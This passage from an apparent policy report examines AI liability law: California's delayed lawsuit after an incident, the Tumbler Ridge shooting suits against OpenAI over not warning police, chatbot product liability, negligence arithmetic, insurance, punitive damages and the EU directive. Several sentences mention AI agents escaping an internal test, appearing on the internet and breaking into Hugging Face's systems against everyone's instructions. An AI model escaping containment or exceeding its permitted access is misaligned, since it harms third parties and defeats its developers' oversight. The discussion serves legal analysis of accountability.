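The state sued 142 days after the 27 June alert and 126 days after the attack ended. The FAA, by comparison, grounded the 737 MAX 9 one day after the panel blew out.

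Part of this delay comes from how courts work. A judge cannot open an investigation and has to wait for a plaintiff, who needs enough evidence to make a case. The state carries the burden of proof, which a licensing law would put on the company. A court also has no technical staff, so the judge must either choose between the experts each side hires or appoint another. These rules protect companies from officials who act on suspicion or out of hostility, but they also give a developer time to keep running a model while the case is argued.

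California's case against Uber and Lyft shows how long even a fast case can take. On 5 May 2020, the state and three cities sued the companies under the Unfair Competition Law and a new employment law, alleging that Uber and Lyft wrongly treated drivers as independent contractors. A judge granted a preliminary injunction 97 days later, on 10 August. An appeal court put the order on hold and then upheld it on 22 October. In November, before the order took effect, voters approved a measure that exempted the companies from the employment law. California could rely on a specific statute, and the facts were mostly public.

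A regulator could have acted sooner in the summer of 2026 only if somebody had told it about the agents. An official with the power to suspend internal tests, as the FRONTIER Act proposes, could have ordered a halt on 27 June if the on-call staff had reported the alert that day. The law would also have needed to define a reportable incident broadly enough to cover an escape that had not yet hurt anyone, which SB 53's definition probably does not do.

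Courts have an advantage in finding out afterwards what happened. Once the case proceeds, the state can demand internal messages and question employees under oath, and a judge can penalise OpenAI for withholding relevant evidence. METR and Redwood examined the seven days that OpenAI chose, but California can ask about the team that saw models on the internet in May, what the on-call staff knew on 27 June, and who decided to start again on 7 July.

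## Private damages claims: who pays for the harm

Any civil penalties that California wins from OpenAI would go to public funds. People injured by an AI system have to bring their own claims under tort law, which lets them sue whoever wrongfully caused the injury. *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) explains that a company owes reasonable care to everyone its activities foreseeably put at risk of physical harm. Dozens of claims over a school shooting in Canada will test how far that duty extends.

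### The Tumbler Ridge shooting

On 10 February 2026 an 18-year-old in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in British Columbia, killed two members of her family at home. She then killed five children and an education assistant at the local secondary school before killing herself.

The previous June, OpenAI's automated tools had flagged her ChatGPT account for conversations about violence. Dupré reports in *OpenAI Hit With Barrage of Lawsuits Over Failure to Report School Shooter* that the staff who reviewed the account saw a credible threat to life and urged executives to warn Canadian police. About a dozen employees reportedly took part in the debate. OpenAI's leaders decided against a warning and closed the account, but she opened a second one. The reviewers could apparently only recommend a warning, and nobody outside OpenAI knew the company was considering one.

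CBS News' *OpenAI sued by families of school shooting victims in Canada's Tumbler Ridge* reports the families' allegation that OpenAI knew the shooter was planning an attack and stayed silent to protect its reputation. They also allege that its leaders feared reporting such users might expose the company to liability as it prepared to go public. OpenAI replies that the account did not meet its threshold for contacting police, which is an imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm. In April Altman apologised to the town for not alerting police, but an apology does not concede that the law required a warning.

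### Did OpenAI have a duty to warn?

The families' claims against OpenAI and Altman include negligence, wrongful death, aiding and abetting, and product liability, according to Edelson PC (2026), the American law firm representing the families. To win a negligence claim, a plaintiff must show that the company owed a duty of care, breached it, and thereby caused the injury.

The duty is probably the hardest part. The law does not usually require anyone to protect a stranger from somebody else's crime. California's Supreme Court made an exception in *Tarasoff* (1976), after a patient told his psychologist that he intended to kill a young woman and then did so. The court held that therapists must take reasonable care to protect the intended victim. OpenAI can argue that it has no such professional relationship with its users, and that a general duty to report them would expose many innocent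 people to police visits.

If ChatGPT encouraged the shooter, or if OpenAI carelessly let her return after the ban, the families can get around this problem by arguing that the company itself added to the danger. The ordinary duty of care would then apply more easily. OpenAI's records of the conversations therefore matter as much as its internal debate.

Causation is also uncertain, because a warning in June might not have prevented a shooting in February. Police had already detained the shooter once under British Columbia's mental health law, and the families allege that the authorities had temporarily removed guns from her home. OpenAI could argue that earlier interventions had failed, while the families could respond that officers who knew this history would have taken a warning seriously.

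Courts sometimes help plaintiffs with this kind of uncertainty. Ramakrishnan's *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* describes a 1962 case in which a ship's captain chose not to search for a sailor last seen more than five hours earlier. Nobody could show that a search would have saved him, but the appeal court made the shipowner pay in full. However, the shipowner clearly had a duty to its sailor, whereas OpenAI disputes that it had one to the people of Tumbler Ridge.

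### Where the cases stand

Seven families sued OpenAI over the Tumbler Ridge mass shooting in federal court in San Francisco on 29 April. Thirty more plaintiffs, including teachers and students, followed in September (Chiang, 2026, *OpenAI faces 30 new lawsuits from witnesses to mass shooting*). British Columbia's premier, David Eby, said OpenAI had prompted the new suits by walking away from mediation (The Canadian Press, 2026, *Eby blames OpenAI for new Tumbler Ridge lawsuits*). The province and a school district have also sued.

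The families chose California largely because they could recover more money there. Canada caps damages for pain and suffering at about C$470,000, and British Columbia often allows parents no compensation for a child's wrongful death, their lawyers told CityNews (*Tumbler Ridge shooting victims' families suing ChatGPT parent company in California*, 2026). If all 37 plaintiffs received the capped amount, the total would be about C$17.4 million, which OpenAI took in within four hours at its August rate of revenue. The cap does not apply to other losses, such as the cost of lifelong care for a child who survived with severe brain injuries.

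OpenAI asked the US court in September to dismiss the cases so that courts in British Columbia could hear them. It argued that the cases depend on the province's policing, mental health care and gun laws, and that the witnesses are there (Weichel (2026), in *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits*). The province replied that the most important evidence, the chat logs and OpenAI's records of its internal review, is in the United States (Capriel (2026), in *British Columbia Says OpenAI Shooting Suit Must Stay In US*). OpenAI took the opposite position in a copyright case that Canadian news organisations brought in Ontario, where it argued unsuccessfully that the United States was the more appropriate place for a trial (Oyen Wiggs Green & Mutala (2026), in *Goliath v. Goliath*). The facts of the two disputes differ, so the positions are not necessarily inconsistent.

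Keeping the cases in California would not guarantee larger awards, because an American judge can apply British Columbia's law to some questions, possibly including damages.

In November OpenAI added a constitutional defence, arguing that conversations with AI deserve the same free-speech protection as books and video games (McIntyre, 2026, *OpenAI asks judge to throw out Tumbler Ridge shooting lawsuits*). This is a better answer to the claim that ChatGPT encouraged the shooter than to the claim that OpenAI should have called the police, since the second claim concerns a report the company didn't make.

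On 3 December Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley refused to keep most of the ChatGPT conversations secret. She allowed OpenAI to redact practical instructions for making weapons and one name, and ordered the plaintiffs' complaints to be made public by 8 December with no other redactions, according to Infobae's *Una jueza de California rechazó ocultar las conversaciones de ChatGPT* (2026). No ruling on OpenAI's requests for dismissal had been reported by then.

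### Is a chatbot a product?

Product liability could help the families because some forms of it do not require proof of carelessness. The main ruling so far came in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a case about a 14-year-old boy in Florida who died by suicide after long conversations with a chatbot. In May 2025 a federal judge refused to dismiss the case. She treated the chatbot app as a product for claims about its design, but not for claims about the ideas it expressed, and declined at that early stage to treat its output as protected speech.

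A judge ruling on a motion to dismiss assumes that the plaintiff's allegations are true. The ruling in *Garcia* therefore established that such a claim could proceed, but did not decide whether the chatbot caused the death. *Garcia* and four related cases settled in January 2026, so no jury decided that question.

Other courts disagree about whether software is a product. Ramakrishnan notes that a Missouri appeals court treated Lyft's ride-hailing app as a product, while a California state judge held that social media platforms were not products but let negligence claims against them continue. A federal judge in the district hearing the Tumbler Ridge cases found that some features of those platforms were products. None of these rulings binds Judge Corley.

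*Raine v. OpenAI* shows how the parties may argue over causation. Matthew and Maria Raine sued in San Francisco after their teenage son Adam died by suicide. Their *First Amended Complaint* claims defective design and failure to warn, under both strict liability and negligence. They had alleged that OpenAI compressed months of safety evaluation for its GPT-4o model into a week to launch before Google. OpenAI answered that it had tested the model thoroughly and that Adam was already mentally ill. A jury could accept both points and still find that the chatbot contributed to his death, since an injury can have several legal causes.

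### Three routes to damages

| Legal rule | What the plaintiff must show, besides the injury and its cause | Main gap for frontier AI |
|---|---|---|
| Negligence | The company failed to take reasonable care | Often excludes purely financial losses |
| Strict liability for abnormally dangerous activities | The activity is unusual and very risky even when people take care | Courts rarely add new activities |
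| Product liability | A defect in manufacture, design or warnings | Generally excludes models the company has not sold or distributed |

In *Your AI Breaks It?*, the law professor Gabriel Weil argues that developing frontier AI resembles abnormally dangerous activities such as keeping a tiger or blasting with dynamite, so a developer should pay for the harm it causes even if it took precautions. He worries that a plaintiff may be unable to identify any reasonable precaution that would have prevented a model's unexpected behaviour.

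Ramakrishnan replies that releasing such a model can itself be careless if the remaining risk is too high. He also objects that strict liability ignores benefits to other people. A model that finds software flaws may help a few criminals and many more defenders, but the developer would pay for the crimes and would not be paid for the attacks it helped prevent. This is a good reason not to impose strict liability for every misuse, but it is weaker when a model acts against everyone's instructions. Ramakrishnan would let a jury infer negligence from a clear malfunction without further evidence.

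In an accident like the Hugging Face break-in, product liability would probably not apply to a model that escaped from an internal test, and negligence law might not help a victim that lost only the money it spent investigating. Ramakrishnan wants courts to extend negligence to such cases when a model does something that would be a crime if a person did it.

### The negligence test in numbers

Judge Learned Hand gave the best-known version of the negligence test in 1947, in a case about a barge that had broken loose. The test requires a precaution when it costs less than the probability of harm multiplied by the size of the harm. If the precaution would reduce the probability but not eliminate it, the calculation uses the reduction instead of the full probability.

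Suppose a company's reviewers think a flagged user has a 1 in 1,000 chance of killing eight people, and that a warning would prevent half of such attacks. If eight deaths count as a loss of $100 million, the warning is worth $50,000 on average (0.001 × 0.5 × $100 million). If the warning costs $11,000, counting staff time, police time and the intrusion on users who turn out to be harmless, the company should give it. It could reasonably stay silent only if the chance of an attack were below about 1 in 4,500.

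These figures are invented, and nobody could have calculated the real ones precisely. Jurors don't normally do this arithmetic. Under California's standard instruction, they consider what a reasonably careful person would have done in the same situation. But the arithmetic shows why a threshold of "imminent" risk may be too high, since a small chance of a very large harm can justify a cheap precaution.

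### A safety framework as evidence

A company's safety framework can help a jury decide what reasonable care required. Van der Merwe and colleagues explain that courts treat a breach of a protective statute as powerful or even conclusive evidence of negligence, and a failure to follow industry standards and best practices as strong evidence. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) concludes that voluntary AI standards therefore already have legal force through tort law.

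A single company's policy normally carries less weight than an industry standard, but a jury can still consider it. In 1968 California's Supreme Court let jurors consider a police department's own driving rules when judging whether an officer had driven carelessly. The rules were evidence of reasonable care but did not define it.

If a company's safety framework lists cyberattacks among its models' dangers, the company will struggle to call a cyberattack unforeseeable. If the framework requires a test before release and the company skips it, the plaintiff can show that the company itself thought the test worthwhile. The plaintiff still has to prove that the test would have led to safeguards that would have prevented the injury.

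SB 53 might help the plaintiff, because California presumes negligence when someone breaks a law designed to prevent the kind of injury that occurred. A plaintiff could argue that this presumption applies when a developer ignores its framework. The developer would answer that the legislature gave only the attorney general power to enforce SB 53, and that it did not intend each company to write its own standard of negligence. The first argument seems weaker, because the presumption can apply even when a statute gives victims no right to sue.

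The evidence can also favour the company. In *Raine*, OpenAI points to its published safety scorecard as proof that GPT-4o passed its tests. The plaintiffs can reply that the tests were too short or measured the wrong things, so complying with a weak policy isn't a complete defence. Following common practice isn't a complete defence either. In a 1932 case, Judge Hand found tugboat owners at fault for lacking working radios that could have received storm warnings, although most of their competitors had none.

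#### Does this punish careful companies?

Suppose two companies release similar models without outside testing, and both models cause the same injury. Only the first company had promised such testing in a written policy. A plaintiff can use the broken promise against that company, so damages claims, like SB 53, give companies a reason to avoid specific promises.

The second company is still exposed to lawsuits, because its victims can use the first company's policy as evidence that outside tests were feasible and that a careful developer considered them necessary. This evidence gets stronger as more companies adopt the precaution. Judges can also tell jurors that breaking an internal rule stricter than the legal standard is not negligent if the company still took reasonable care.

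This answer is weaker for information about risks. A company that investigates a danger may create the documents that later prove it knew, and knowingly disregarding a danger can lead to punitive damages, which are added to the victim's compensation to punish the wrongdoer. OpenAI's monitoring gave the Tumbler Ridge families some of their best evidence. If the company had never examined conversations, the families would have had to argue that it should have.

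The same incentive can affect how a company releases a model. If customers use the model through the company's servers, the company's logs may record who used it for an attack. If the company publishes the weights, victims may never learn which model the attacker used. That makes causation harder to prove, even though the release was riskier.

Van der Merwe and colleagues suggest that legislators require companies to investigate and document risks, or count this work as evidence that a company took care. Ramakrishnan proposes extra damages for a developer that did not try to discover and disclose the harm it caused, or did not hire independent evaluators. Another option he gives is to penalise a developer whose model caused a catastrophe if the developer had not used a precaution that a comparable company had adopted. A company would then gain little protection by leaving a precaution out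 of its own policy, but companies might become more reluctant to share new safety methods with competitors.

### When the harm exceeds the company's assets

Ramakrishnan uses an example to illustrate Polinsky and Shavell's point about harm that exceeds a company's assets. A developer with $5 billion in assets has a model that might cause $200 billion of harm, and it can choose among three safety programmes. The table shows the developer's costs if it must pay for any disaster, whether or not it was careless.

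| Safety programme | Cost | Chance of disaster | Expected harm to the public | Company's expected liability | Company's total expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | 2% | $4 billion | $100 million | $100 million |
| Basic | $10 million | 1% | $2 billion | $50 million | $60 million |
| Advanced | $50 million | 0.5% | $1 billion | $25 million | $75 million |
| Comprehensive | $200 million | 0.1% | $200 million | $5 million | $205 million |

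The comprehensive programme is the best choice for society. It costs $150 million more than the advanced one and prevents another $800 million of expected harm, so it passes Hand's test. But the company can lose only $5 billion, so if it considers only its own costs, it will choose the basic programme.

Ramakrishnan argues that negligence law works better here than strict liability because a careful company can avoid paying damages. His figures partly support this. If courts required the advanced programme, the company would adopt it, since spending $50 million to avoid all liability is cheaper than the $60 million total for the basic programme. If courts required the comprehensive programme, the company would still choose the basic one, because the comprehensive programme costs $200 million and the company expects to lose only $100 million in compensation even if it takes no precautions.

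The largest developers have much more than $5 billion, but a pandemic could cost trillions, and a company's value would probably collapse after it caused one. Ramakrishnan adds that a company facing ruin after an accident may take even larger risks to try to earn enough to survive. He and his co-authors therefore see liability as a supplement to regulation. Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, disagrees, because liability makes developers bear the risks they impose on others. But he recognises that ordinary damages cannot do this for the largest disasters.

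#### Compulsory insurance

Insurance can pay victims more than the company itself could. In Ramakrishnan's example, if the insurer charges the company according to its actual risk, the comprehensive programme becomes the cheapest choice once victims can collect more than $37.5 billion. If a law also prohibited release without insurance, an insurer would in effect hold a halt right, because it could refuse cover.

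The United States has required nuclear power plants to carry insurance since 1957. Their operators must now together provide about $16 billion of cover, and the law caps their liability at roughly that amount. An AI insurer would have to price disasters that have never happened, without the decades of accident data that nuclear insurers have. Van der Merwe and colleagues warn that insurers might be unable to cover such risks and might supervise their clients less effectively than supporters expect. An insurer that charged every developer the same premium would remove much of the financial reward for being careful.

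#### Punitive damages for near misses

In *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk* and related work, Weil proposes punitive damages when a model causes a smaller harm in a way that shows it could have caused a disaster. The company would then pay for the risk of a catastrophe before one happens.

Suppose a release has a 2% chance of causing a $100 million accident and a 0.1% chance of causing a related $1 trillion catastrophe. The expected harm from the catastrophe is $1 billion, but the developer has only $100 billion, so it expects to pay only $100 million of that harm, which leaves $900 million uncovered. A court could make up the difference by adding $45 billion to the damages for the smaller accident ($900 million ÷ 2%).

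This would deter a rational company while it could still pay, but no court could know the chance of a catastrophe so precisely. If the true chance were a tenth as high, the right addition would be $4.5 billion. American courts also usually reserve punitive damages for malicious or reckless conduct, and $45 billion would be 450 times the compensation. The US Supreme Court wrote in 2003 that few awards far above a single-digit multiple of compensation would be constitutional. Weil's proposal has some support, however, because the Court upheld an award of 526 times compensation in 1993, partly because the defendant's scheme could have done much more harm.

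#### Liability shields

Some proposals would reduce liability in return for safety work. Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, suggests that government-supervised private bodies certify developers that volunteer. A certified developer would be protected from tort claims over customers' misuse of its models. This is attractive because the certifier would set its conditions before anyone was hurt, whereas a jury decides afterwards.

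Victims would bear the cost if the certifier's conditions were too weak. Such a shield might have blocked much of the Tumbler Ridge litigation, since the shooter was a customer. Van der Merwe and colleagues add that a protected company has less reason to do more than the certificate requires, which could keep safety practice from improving while researchers are still learning what works. California's SB 813 avoids this by treating an audit only as evidence.

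### The European Union's alternative

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, defines software, including AI systems, as a product, whereas American courts are divided on the question. The directive exempts free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. The new rules apply to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, and the 1985 directive still covers earlier ones.

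A claimant must prove a defect, damage and a causal link between them, but does not have to prove carelessness. A product is defective if it is less safe than the law requires or than people are entitled to expect. In deciding this, judges must consider the product's foreseeable uses and its ability to learn after release. The manufacturer can also be liable for defects that arise later through updates it controls.

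Several rules address the difficulties that American plaintiffs face. Once a claimant has made a plausible case, a court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence, and must presume a defect if the company refuses. The court must also presume a defect if the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of damage, or obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the claimant may need to show only that a defect or causal link is likely. The company can rebut these presumptions.

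Because liability under the directive does not depend on fault, a company gains less by keeping its safety policy vague or not recording what it knows. But the directive lets a company escape liability if scientific knowledge at the time could not have revealed the defect, unless a member state has removed that defence. Developers could try to use this defence for behaviour that nobody knew how to predict.

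The directive would cover only part of a case like Tumbler Ridge. Victims could claim that ChatGPT's design was defective because it encouraged violence, but a failure to call the police is not obviously a product defect. They would need to bring that claim under national negligence law. The European Commission proposed a separate directive to make fault-based claims over AI easier to prove, but withdrew it in 2025.

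Under the new directive, only individuals can claim compensation. They can claim for death, physical or medically recognised psychological injury, damage to private property, and loss of data that they do not use professionally. A company could not use the directive to recover its costs after an AI agent attacked its systems. The old directive let member states cap a manufacturer's total liability for identical defective products at €70 million or more, but the new one does not. The new directive also does not require manufacturers to carry insurance, so people harmed in a large disaster would still depend on what the manufacturer could pay, or on any compensation fund their government chose to create.
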